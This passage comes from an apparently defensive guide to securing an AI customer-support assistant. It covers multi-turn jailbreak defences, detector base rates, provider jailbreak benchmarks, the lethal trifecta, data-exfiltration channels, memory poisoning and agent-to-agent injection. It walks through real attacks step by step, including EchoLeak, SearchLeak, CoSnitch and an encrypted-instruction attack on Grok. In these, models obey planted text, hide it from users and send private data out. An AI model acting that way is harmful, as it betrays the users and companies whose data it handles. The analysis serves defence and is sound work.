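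The defence refused the first message in 18 per cent of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 29 per cent on Llama-3-8B. On both models, it caught most of the remaining attacks at the second message. An attack that revealed less of its aim in each message would presumably take longer to catch, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic fell by at most 1.5 points. A bigger problem is the delay of about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card, most of it spent reading the history. That would be acceptable for an assistant that drafts emails but too slow for a live chat.

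The shop would also need to check each answer before sending it. The existing design checks afterwards, on the assumption that one slightly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, but here one confirmed discount does. The shop would need to change the permanent refusal too, because a single false alarm would leave a genuine customer stuck. XSTest can't measure that harm because its prompts are single questions.

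### Misleading the attacker's judge

An adaptive attacker needs to know whether the last message made progress. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with that feedback by rewording every answer from the model before it reaches the user. The reworded answer keeps its meaning but seems more harmful to a judge. The attacker then mistakes a harmless answer for progress and builds the next message on it, or stops, believing the attack has worked.

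To build the rewriter, the researchers took about 18,000 moderately harmful answers and generated several rewordings of each. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored the rewordings, and another model checked that the meaning hadn't changed. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn low-scoring wordings into high-scoring ones. In use, a second check compares each rewrite with the original. If the meaning has changed, the model tries again, up to five times.

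Across five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, the average success rate fell from 58.3 to 8.6 per cent. Llama Guard, used as an ordinary filter, reduced it only to 48.1 per cent, and Qwen3Guard, the best of the conventional filters, to 40.4 per cent. Both check each turn separately. NBF and TCA, which track risk across the conversation, did worse, at 50.2 and 54.2 per cent. A session-level filter is therefore not necessarily better than a good turn-level one, even though it has more information. Ma and colleagues got far better results by reading the history, but they tested much smaller models, so the two sets of figures don't show which defence is stronger.

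Part of D-Judge's success comes from attackers stopping too soon. Gong and colleagues judged each attack by the model's original answer when the attack ended, so an attacker fooled into stopping early counted as a failure. When they let X-Teaming continue after its judge had given the top score, its success rate was 30.8 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent when it stopped and 73.0 per cent without the defence. In a separate test with a different scoring prompt, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6 to 6.4 per cent when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2 to 34.8 per cent with GPT-5.4. Warning the judge that answers might have been reworded made almost no difference.

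Ordinary answers got slightly worse. GPT-4's average on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, dropped from 8.99 to 8.34, though its scores for following precise instructions barely changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts in normal use, or about two and a half seconds for a 300-token reply.

For the support assistant, this is probably the wrong defence. A customer looking for a discount above 10 per cent can read the number in the reply, and a rewrite that preserves the meaning will still include it. Gong and colleagues also expect the defence to fail against prompts that an attacker has already refined on another model, which would include the two messages copied from a forum. The defence makes more sense for a general chatbot that faces automated attacks.

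### Removing old text from the context

If earlier messages make a forbidden request look legitimate, the feature could drop those messages before calling the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' findings on framing give this approach some support.

Wei and colleagues' replays are less encouraging. The last few messages of an attack were often enough for it to succeed, and shortening the history could even help the attacker. Deleting old text can also remove refusals that would have helped the model recognize the attack. Cutting enough history to stop most attacks would leave the assistant unable to understand a customer who replies "yes, the second one".

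It would be safer to replace the old wording with facts from the shop's records, such as the order number and the compensation already granted. Developers use a similar approach against injected instructions. The monitor can still keep the full transcript, because its record doesn't have to match the model's context.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 malicious conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.94 per cent of its flags are right.

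The general formula for the share of correct flags is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of conversations that are malicious, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it flags. When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. A detector that caught all 100 attackers would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 8.7 per cent. Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they varied their thresholds: attacks were easy to score highly, and the difficulty was in not flagging harmless requests. Their risk rater reacted to words such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process.

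It also matters whether the 1 per cent applies to conversations or to messages. If a filter that checks each message separately flags 1 per cent of innocent messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 10 per cent of innocent ten-message conversations at least once.

Blocking on every flag would turn away about 105 innocent customers for each attacker. Few shops would accept that, and the blocked customers would include many people with real complaints, who are more likely to argue and ask for exceptions. Slowing flagged conversations does less harm. A short delay or a daily limit on new threads inconveniences genuine customers somewhat, but can prevent dozens of attempts by an attacker.

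Having a person review every flag would take about 500 hours, at three minutes each. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully if only about one in a hundred flags is a real attack. A member of staff already reads each of the support assistant's drafts, so the system can show a warning beside the draft, which takes seconds to consider and doesn't block anyone's request.

The shop can make a larger share of its flags correct by checking only conversations where an attack could have succeeded. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations end in an offer of compensation, and all 100 attackers are among them. The same detector would then flag 95 attackers and 199 innocent customers, so about a third of its flags would be correct. Staff could review all 294 cases in two working days.

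A second, slower check on flagged conversations would also help, without delaying most customers. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attackers and 100 innocent customers would still be flagged. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. For example, an angry but honest email can mislead both checks.

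### The privacy cost of linking sessions

Cross-session monitoring requires the shop to store what people write and link it to them. Support emails contain home addresses, complaints about staff and sometimes details of an illness that explains a late return. A store of linked transcripts would be a tempting target for data exfiltration, and an employee investigating one flag might read months of correspondence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it.

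The shop can get much of the benefit without the transcripts. It needs only a running total of compensation for each order to stop a customer from combining three vouchers. It can slow someone who keeps reopening a refused request by counting recent refusals for each account, and this count can expire after a few weeks. A patient attacker could wait for the count to expire and try again, but that seems an acceptable risk for a shop. A service that could help someone cause serious physical harm might reasonably decide otherwise.

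Accounts and order numbers are fairly reliable identifiers. Network addresses are unreliable because a family, an office or a whole mobile network may share one, which would lead the shop to attribute one person's behaviour to another. Determined attackers open new accounts, so the most complete records will usually be those of honest, regular customers.

### What the model provider covers

The company that supplies the model has its own safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, lists five: removing dangerous material from training data, further training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing before release. The review concerns models helping with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, where providers have put much of their effort. Davies' *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by a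 researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. The institute eventually jailbroke every system it tested.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares providers by the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, largely from published research and public forums, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

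The candidates went through three rounds of testing, separately for each model and area. An attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24 new ones, and finally at least 75 per cent of the full 72. Timm and colleagues call an attack that passes the last round a universal jailbreak, because an attacker can reuse it for most requests in that area. The table shows how many they found and the average cost of finding one by random search.

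| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, since the search found nothing. All the costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, describes the ranking as a floor and warns that a model with no universal jailbreak is not certified as secure. The counts may also be too low, because in a check of 600 answers against human labels, the automated scoring missed 24 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2 per cent of failures as successes.

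The bigger gap for multi-turn jailbreaks is that the tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Some attacks included a follow-up, but its wording was fixed in advance. So GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result doesn't show how it would do against X-Teaming, which sometimes got past GPT-5.6 Luna. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88 per cent.

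A developer who chooses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may get much less protection. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested. One of these attacks had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged after about 15 minutes of effort.

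The other two took 45 and 150 minutes and needed control over the system prompt, and one also needed control over the opening words of the model's answer. Customers of the support assistant control neither, unless the shop's code lets them. The attack from social media needed only a user's message. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer of open-weight models can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a shop running such a model would have to add its own filters.

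Newer models do better on the most dangerous subjects. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes single-turn and multi-turn attacks, put the chance of a single attempt getting help from GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models. Of those messages, 2.8 per cent got past the models' safeguards, and only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

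A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each try had an independent 2.9 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why it helps to limit attempts by account even when the model resists most attacks.

None of these tests measures how well a model keeps to a shop's discount limit. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December, covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. A provider cannot know that the largest discount this shop allows is 10 per cent, or that the person asking about an order isn't the one who placed it.

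The provider also can't tell which threads come from the same customer unless the shop sends an identifier with each call, because all of the shop's calls normally arrive under the shop's own account. Only the shop has the customer accounts, order numbers and record of past compensation, so it has to do the cross-session monitoring itself.

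## How a prompt can make a model send data out

A customer who talks the support assistant into a larger discount succeeds once the shop honours the offer. But when someone emails the assistant to learn another customer's address, the model has to follow the instruction, and then the address has to get from the shop's systems to the attacker.

### The stages of a leak

Suppose the attacker's email contains an instruction to look up a stranger's order and include the delivery address in the output. The theft succeeds only if the chain holds through five stages:

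1. **Untrusted text enters the context.** The shop's code receives the email and pastes it in after the system prompt. It can leave out parts the task doesn't need, such as invisible text, but an assistant that answers emails has to read them.
2. **The model treats the text as an instruction.** The code calls the model and gets back a request to look up the stranger's order. Training and filters make this less likely without ruling it out.
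3. **The system collects private data.** The code runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. It could instead refuse any order that doesn't belong to the verified sender. If the private data is already in the context, the attacker can skip this stage.
4. **The model puts the data into an output.** This might be a draft, a web address or the input to a tool. The code can search the output for personal details, but the model may have encoded them. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a security company's 2025 account of an attack on ChatGPT, describes how the attack became reliable once the researchers had the model encode the data first.
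5. **An outbound channel carries the data away.** An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the system. The shop's code, a browser or a mail server does the sending, and the shop can restrict where each may send.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured a chain of this kind from end to end. The agent automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned, including the page's title and a description that visitors don't normally see. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The attacker's text told the agent to send a secret from its context to another server. Over 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89 per cent of the time, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. The summary was typically harmless, because the secret had left in a separate web request.

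The 89 per cent figure is weak evidence about current products. The model had only 7 billion parameters, its system prompt contained only the format for using tools, and the researchers had placed the secret in its context from the start. But whatever the model, a filter that checks only the answer can't detect data sent by another route.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together may let an attacker steal data from a system: it has access to private data, it processes untrusted content, and it can communicate externally.

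The developer's own code can control each of these conditions, which isn't true of whether the model obeys an injected instruction.

Each condition is also necessary for this kind of theft. Without untrusted text, an outsider has no way to give the model instructions. Without private data, a hijacked model has nothing worth stealing. Without an outbound channel, the model may collect a customer's address, but the attacker never receives it. Removing any one condition therefore prevents the theft, however persuasive the injected text is. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks doesn't offer the same assurance, because an attacker can keep looking for one that gets through. Willison concludes in his collection *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* that external communication is generally the easiest condition to remove.

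One of the three conditions has to be missing from the whole system, not just from one tool. A tool that reads email and a tool that fetches web pages may each seem safe until someone connects both to the same model. Willison is especially worried about users who combine tools from different suppliers, since no supplier can fix the combination. A single tool can also meet all three conditions, for example if it reads public comments, opens private files and posts replies.

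Removing one condition doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. An assistant with no outbound channel could still delete a file or approve a fraudulent refund. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader analysis based on a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A refund tool is a sink even if it sends no data. The trifecta is quicker to apply when the only concern is data theft.

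External communication is the easiest condition to overlook. The support assistant obviously reads private orders and strangers' emails. It is less obvious that its drafts can carry data out, because none of its three tools appears to send anything. A member of staff will send the draft to whoever wrote the email. If the helpdesk page loads images in drafts, opening one can also send data to an attacker's server before anyone decides whether to send the reply.

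Developers may miss that second route because the browser makes the request and the route isn't in the assistant's list of tools. They may also think of fetching a web page as only reading, although it sends the page's address to a server. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless".

### Outbound channels

Most of the channels depend on how web addresses work. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends the full address it is requesting to the website, which commonly records it in a log. An address can include extra text after the site's name. If the model puts a customer's postcode in an address on the attacker's site and that address is loaded, the attacker can read the postcode in the log, even if no page exists at that address.

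**Images.** Many chat interfaces turn image markup in the model's answer into a picture, which the browser fetches automatically. This allows a zero-click attack, which requires nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. By 2024, Rehberger had reported this weakness in at least 11 products. A fix in one version of a product may not cover the others. After OpenAI restricted images in ChatGPT, its mobile apps remained vulnerable, and a desktop app released later also lacked the restriction.

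A link normally leaks the data in its address only when someone clicks it. The visible text can be an innocent phrase, and the address can contain characters that don't show on the screen. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram remove the need for a click because they fetch the linked page to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that the preview makes the same type of request as a click. A developer who connects an existing assistant to a messaging app may therefore give data a new way out without changing the assistant.

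**Web requests by tools.** A tool that opens web pages sends out whatever address the model gives it. A model that can't write its own addresses can still leak data through the links it chooses. Willison describes a July 2026 attack in which a page contained one link for each letter of the alphabet, with further links after each choice, and an assistant spelled out the user's name by following them. Each choice among 26 links reveals about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26).

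**Requests from the provider's servers.** When a browser on an office computer loads an image, the request crosses the company's network, where a security gateway can record or block it. When the model provider runs the browsing tool, the request goes straight from the provider's data centre to the attacker. The company's logs record only an encrypted connection to the provider, which looks like normal use. Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that allowed this kind of attack, and OpenAI has since fixed it. According to The Record, the researchers believe such an attack leaves a business customer with no network-level evidence. To investigate one, the company would need the provider's record of what the provider's tools did.

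A prompt can make an assistant save private data to a folder that outsiders can read, or make a private file public by changing its permissions. It can also make the assistant upload files to a service the developer trusts. In a January 2026 case that Willison describes, the system allowed traffic only to approved sites, but one of them accepted uploads from anyone with an account. The attacker supplied their own account details, so they could collect the files later.

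A model can send data out in messages such as emails, replies to support tickets, comments on public pages and calendar invitations. The message doesn't have to be addressed to the attacker. Willison describes an assistant that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened one of these emails, the images in it could send data to an outside server.

A model can leak data through a search query because whoever runs the search service receives the text of the query. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the attacker runs a server that poses as a search or documentation service. The agent reads the user's stored name, contact details and conversation history, then sends them to the server in requests that look like ordinary retrieval. The attacker in this study had tampered with the model itself, so the study shows that data can leave this way but not how easily an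 injected instruction could make that happen.

An attacker can also split the data across several requests, much as a multi-turn jailbreak splits its aim across several messages. When Lan and colleagues tried this, the amount leaked in any single request fell by 73 per cent on their measure, and the attack got past simple filters that inspected requests one at a time.

### Instructions that act in a later session

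An assistant with memory can leak data long after the attacker's text has left the context. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing the false claim that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant that accepts this claim may leak one invoice. If it has memory, it may also store the instruction as a preference and forward every later invoice.

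Checking each session separately for the trifecta is therefore misleading. The session that reads the email may involve no private data, and the session that sends the invoices may involve no outside text except what comes from memory. Any memory the system creates from untrusted text is also untrusted.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages of such an attack separately. They hid instructions in documents to make an assistant store a false fact about its user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a particular site. The attacker couldn't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations.

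How often the assistant stored the false memory depended heavily on the model. When the model managed its own memory and the goal involved a later action, it did so in 6.5 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91.5 per cent with GPT-5.5. Data exfiltration goals tended to be harder to plant than commercial ones.

The later stages varied less. When the user's next request was on a related topic, the system retrieved the false memory 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and the models acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of the sessions where it was in their context. For unrelated requests, the retrieval rate was 13 to 18 per cent, and the rate at which models acted on the memory was 6 to 17 per cent. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of tests with related requests, depending on the model.

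*Bad Memory in Agents* reports a similar pattern for two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Outside content rarely got them to overwrite their own memory files, but instructions already in those files reliably affected later sessions. Once saved, an instruction looks like something the user wanted, so the best time to stop the attack is before the system saves it.

An agent's vulnerability depends on the design of its memory as well as on the model. Yang and colleagues gave agents sequences of 3 to 35 tasks and added one malicious instruction to a tool result in the first task. They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, using instructions that another model had refined for each system. The table gives the results as percentages.

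| Memory system | Sequences where it stored the instruction | Later tasks where it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks where the agent carried it out | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 44 | 71 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 30 | 67 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 21 | 40 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 9 | 30 |

Graphiti stored the instruction every time but seldom retrieved it. Its search returns short facts about how people and things are related, and these often omit the original wording. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. Neither system was designed as a defence, and refining the instruction made the attack more effective against both.

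Memories of ordinary conversations weakened the attack. In this test, the sequences were longer and mixed different kinds of task, and about 50 conversations were already in memory. The agent never carried out the instruction with Letta, but with Memora it did so at least once in 45 per cent of sequences.

The instruction could also spread within the memory. An agent that obeyed it might save a record of what it had done, and that record could prompt the same action later. Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough. The shop would need to know which email each of the support assistant's memories came from, so it could remove everything derived from a malicious email.

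### Instructions passed between agents

Larger products often divide work among several agents. An orchestrator agent receives the user's request, splits it into parts and passes them to specialised agents. Each specialised agent may lack one of the conditions for a leak, but the orchestrator can connect agents that together meet them all.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a system in which an orchestrator directs two agents, one that queries an employee database and one that sends emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to see it. An attacker without that permission couldn't get the numbers by jailbreaking the system directly, because the agent couldn't read the private table for them.

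The attacker instead puts an instruction in the public table, in a field meant for a department's name, and waits. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. An employee with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted instruction while looking for the answer.
3. It retrieves the social security numbers, which it can do because this employee has permission.
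4. It returns them to the orchestrator, with a request to email them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the message.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten such instructions, each in two versions, only one of which used knowledge of how the database was organised. They ran each model 3,000 times across three database sizes and counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of questions an employee would have to ask before one attack succeeded.

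| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no success on the others | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Hiding the database layout helped only a little with the most vulnerable models. Claude Sonnet 4's result also depended on the channel. In a version without the email agent, the planted instructions were to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. If the attacker knew the layout, this succeeded about once in every 9 to 12 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that Claude's training had made it less likely to send data to suspicious email addresses, though they didn't test this. A developer who counted only emails and web requests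 as outbound channels would have missed the copying between tables.

A resistant orchestrator didn't protect the system either. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording.

Naik and colleagues estimate that even a success rate of one in 500 could expose the data within five days at a company with 100 employees. This estimate is too pessimistic for most databases, because it appears to assume that every employee asks a relevant question every day. All five test questions were about department names, the field that held the instruction. The rates are also out of date, because the models are from 2025. But the attack relies on one agent trusting another's output, and switching to a newer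 model doesn't change that design.

### Leaks that need no third party

Some leaks involve no injected instruction from an outsider. The user receives the data in an ordinary reply, so blocking images and web requests doesn't prevent the leak.

A user can sometimes get the model to reveal its system prompt. For the support assistant, the damage depends on what the shop put in the prompt. A customer who learns the exact conditions for a 10 per cent discount can invent a complaint that meets them. If a developer had included the password for the order database, the customer might get into the database without going through the assistant. A filter that searches replies for the prompt's exact wording would miss a translation or summary of it, so the shop should write the prompt as though customers will read it.

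The other common example is retrieval that ignores the user's permissions. Suppose the shop lets the assistant search old support tickets to see how staff handled similar complaints. The search tool divides the tickets into passages and returns those closest in meaning to the new email, without checking who may read them. Even without an attack, a reasonable question about a broken lamp could bring up another customer's complaint about the same lamp, including their name and address, and the model might copy these into its draft.

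The same thing can happen inside a company. An employee asks an assistant about pay, and the search finds a salary file that the employee couldn't have opened directly. This happens when the search uses the assistant's own account, which can read everything, instead of the employee's permissions. Permissions can also go out of date if the search index keeps its own copy of a file after someone restricts the original.

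The code has to apply the user's permissions before it retrieves any data. Telling the model to keep other people's data confidential isn't enough, because the data is already in its context and a jailbreak may get it out. The permission check that Naik and colleagues built into their test system would stop an employee without access from reading coworkers' social security numbers, whether by accident or on purpose. It didn't stop the OMNI-LEAK attack, because the attacker's instruction ran with the permissions of the employee who asked the question.

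## How separate weaknesses combined in real products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and meetings. Like the database agent in OMNI-LEAK, it works with the permissions of whoever asks. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit those permissions by sending an employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. Microsoft and Aim Labs made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws.

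The attack had to get past several protections that Microsoft had built against this kind of theft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) go through them one at a time in *EchoLeak*. They worked from public material, ran no experiments and couldn't inspect Microsoft's filters, so some of their explanations are inferences.

### EchoLeak, control by control

The attacker had no account at the company and could only send email. The employee didn't have to open the message. Sooner or later the employee would ask Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search step would retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents.

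Microsoft used a classifier, which it calls XPIA (for "cross-prompt injection attempt"), to catch text that tries to give the assistant orders. The classifier relied on such text looking different from normal correspondence. Aim Labs got its email past the classifier by wording it as a request to the human recipient. Coworkers often ask each other to gather project documents, so the wording gave little sign of an attack. The request was suspicious because it came from a stranger, which a classifier that looks only at wording can't detect.

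Copilot then had the stranger's text and the company's documents in the same context. The outside text got the model to use the company's internal data, which Aim Labs calls an "LLM scope violation". File permissions didn't prevent this because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. The email also included an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee had no hint of where the odd output came from.

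Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so to get the data out, Aim Labs had it put the data in a web address. Microsoft had anticipated this too, with a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But Markdown, the markup Copilot uses to format its answers, has two ways to write a link. The address can come straight after the visible text or further down under a label. The filter recognised only the first form, while the program that displayed the answer accepted both. Web developers will know this kind of flaw, in which an attacker exploits a difference in how two programs read the same text.

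At this point the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link. Aim Labs removed the need for a click by using an image, which the browser loads automatically.

Microsoft also had a protection against that, a content security policy. This is an allow-list that a website sends to the browser, naming the sites from which a page may load images and other material. The browser blocks everything else. Ordinary code enforces the policy, so no wording in an email can override it. When the image pointed at the attacker's server, the browser blocked it.

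The policy worked only if approved sites did not pass requests on to other sites. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that previews web pages and would fetch any address it received. Aim Labs had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the stolen data. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. Copilot and Teams were both confused deputies in this chain, since Copilot read the data on the attacker's behalf and Teams sent it.

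The same thing could happen to the support assistant. Suppose the shop's helpdesk page loads images only from the shop's own domain, but that domain also hosts a tool that shrinks product photos and accepts the address of any picture on the web. The shop has then unknowingly approved a relay to outside servers.

### Why several layers were not enough

A common argument for adding layers holds for attackers who make blind attempts. If four controls each stop nine attacks in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. Aim Labs instead looked for a way past each control in turn, and a gap in a link filter stays open until someone repairs it. Building such a chain is therefore closer in effort to four separate searches than to 10,000 blind attempts. The layers still mattered, because without the content security policy the researchers would have needed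 no further bypass after the image.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's later changes strip images and the missed form of link from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Stripping the links closes the route Aim Labs used. Excluding external messages removes one of the three conditions for a leak, but it makes Copilot less useful to anyone whose work involves customers or suppliers.

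Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. This description fits the record better than Reddy and Gujral's statement that people had mostly considered prompt injection theoretical until then, since Rehberger had reported many image leaks by 2024. EchoLeak stands out because it got through a whole set of protections at a company that had prepared for such an attack.

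### The 2026 cases

Security companies described five more attacks of this kind during 2026. The table gives the main facts of each.

| Case | Entry point | Data at risk | Way out | What the user does | Fix | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, June) | A link that opens Copilot's search with a prompt filled in | Emails, calendar, company files | An image request that Bing passes on | Clicks the link | Fixed by mid-June | None reported |
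| CoSnitch (Microsoft Copilot, August) | A link that runs a prompt, and a web page that alters Copilot's memory | Conversations with Copilot, plus any connected mail, files and calendar | Transfer to the attacker's server | Clicks the link, or asks for a summary of the page | Fixed in mid-August | None found by its discoverer |
| Grok (August) | A web page with encrypted instructions | Chat history | A tool with internet access | Asks for a summary of the page | Still worked on 19 August | None reported |
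| Atlassian Rovo (reported in May) | An uploaded file, a support ticket or other outside text | Project tickets, internal documents, connected services | A tool that opens web addresses | Asks an ordinary question | Still open more than two months after the report | None reported |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, December) | An unopened email | Whatever the user is allowed to read | Bing, the processing of saved files, or the code sandbox | Asks an ordinary question | Fixed on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November | None known to its discoverers |

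#### SearchLeak

A link to Copilot's search page can include a search query in its address. Researchers at Varonis, a data-security company, found that Copilot treated this query as instructions (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft site, so anti-phishing tools were unlikely to block it.

When the employee clicked, the attacker's text arrived as though the employee had typed it. Better separation between instructions and retrieved data might have helped against EchoLeak, but it would have made no difference here because the model would have correctly classified the text as coming from the user's side.

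The researchers also needed a way to get an image into the answer. Microsoft's protection turned any active markup into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot's answers appear on the screen as they are written, so the browser requested the image before the protection ran. To satisfy the content security policy, the researchers used Bing, an approved site whose search-by-image feature fetches an image from any address it receives.

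Taler points out that the timing flaw and the forged server request are both long-familiar types of bug, and that neither would have been usable here without the injection. The attack needed all three. In the worked example, the attacker steals the subject line of one email. Many services put a login code there, and an attacker who already has someone's password may need only that code.

#### CoSnitch

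Varonis found CoSnitch mainly by repeatedly asking Copilot about its own restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. When Copilot refused a request, it usually explained why, and the researchers used the explanation to choose their next question. Eventually they learned how to write a link that would run a prompt as soon as someone clicked it.

This resembles a strategy-refinement attack, except that the long conversation took place beforehand, in the researchers' own account. The victim only clicks once, and a monitor that reads the victim's conversation wouldn't find any gradual escalation. To catch this kind of preparation, a developer has to look for accounts that repeatedly ask how the filters and tools work. Curious customers do that too, so it is only weak evidence of an attack.

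A click alone exposed what the victim had told Copilot in their sessions. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the prompt could collect data from those too. Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The researchers describe these instructions as "persisting forever", which presumably means until someone deletes the entry. The instructions survived a password change and a new device, so resetting passwords after a suspected break-in would not remove them.

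Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and fixed it about eight months later. TechRadar could only speculate about what the fix changed. If Microsoft only told Copilot to stop explaining its refusals, that would slow the next researcher but leave the flaws already found in place.

#### Grok

The attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, got past input filters by encrypting its instructions. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) explains that a filter examines text but doesn't run programs, so it can't decrypt properly encrypted text even when the key is on the same page. Grok could run programs, and the page led it to decrypt the instructions with its own code tool, so they came back as program output. According to Adversa AI, Grok trusted that output more than it would have trusted the page. It then used a tool with internet access to send the user's chat history to the attacker.

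Older tricks of this kind used simple codes that a model can decode unaided. Strong encryption forces the model to use the code tool, and developers can look for that tool use. Summarizing a page rarely requires decrypting text and then sending a web request that contains private data. This sequence is suspicious regardless of what the hidden text contains, even though each step may be legitimate on its own.

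Adversa AI used a direct version of the method to make Google's Gemini produce material it normally refuses to provide. This jailbreak took no data. Its success rate fell sharply between June and August, but the Grok attack, which Adversa AI had reported to xAI in June, still worked on 19 August.

#### Atlassian Rovo

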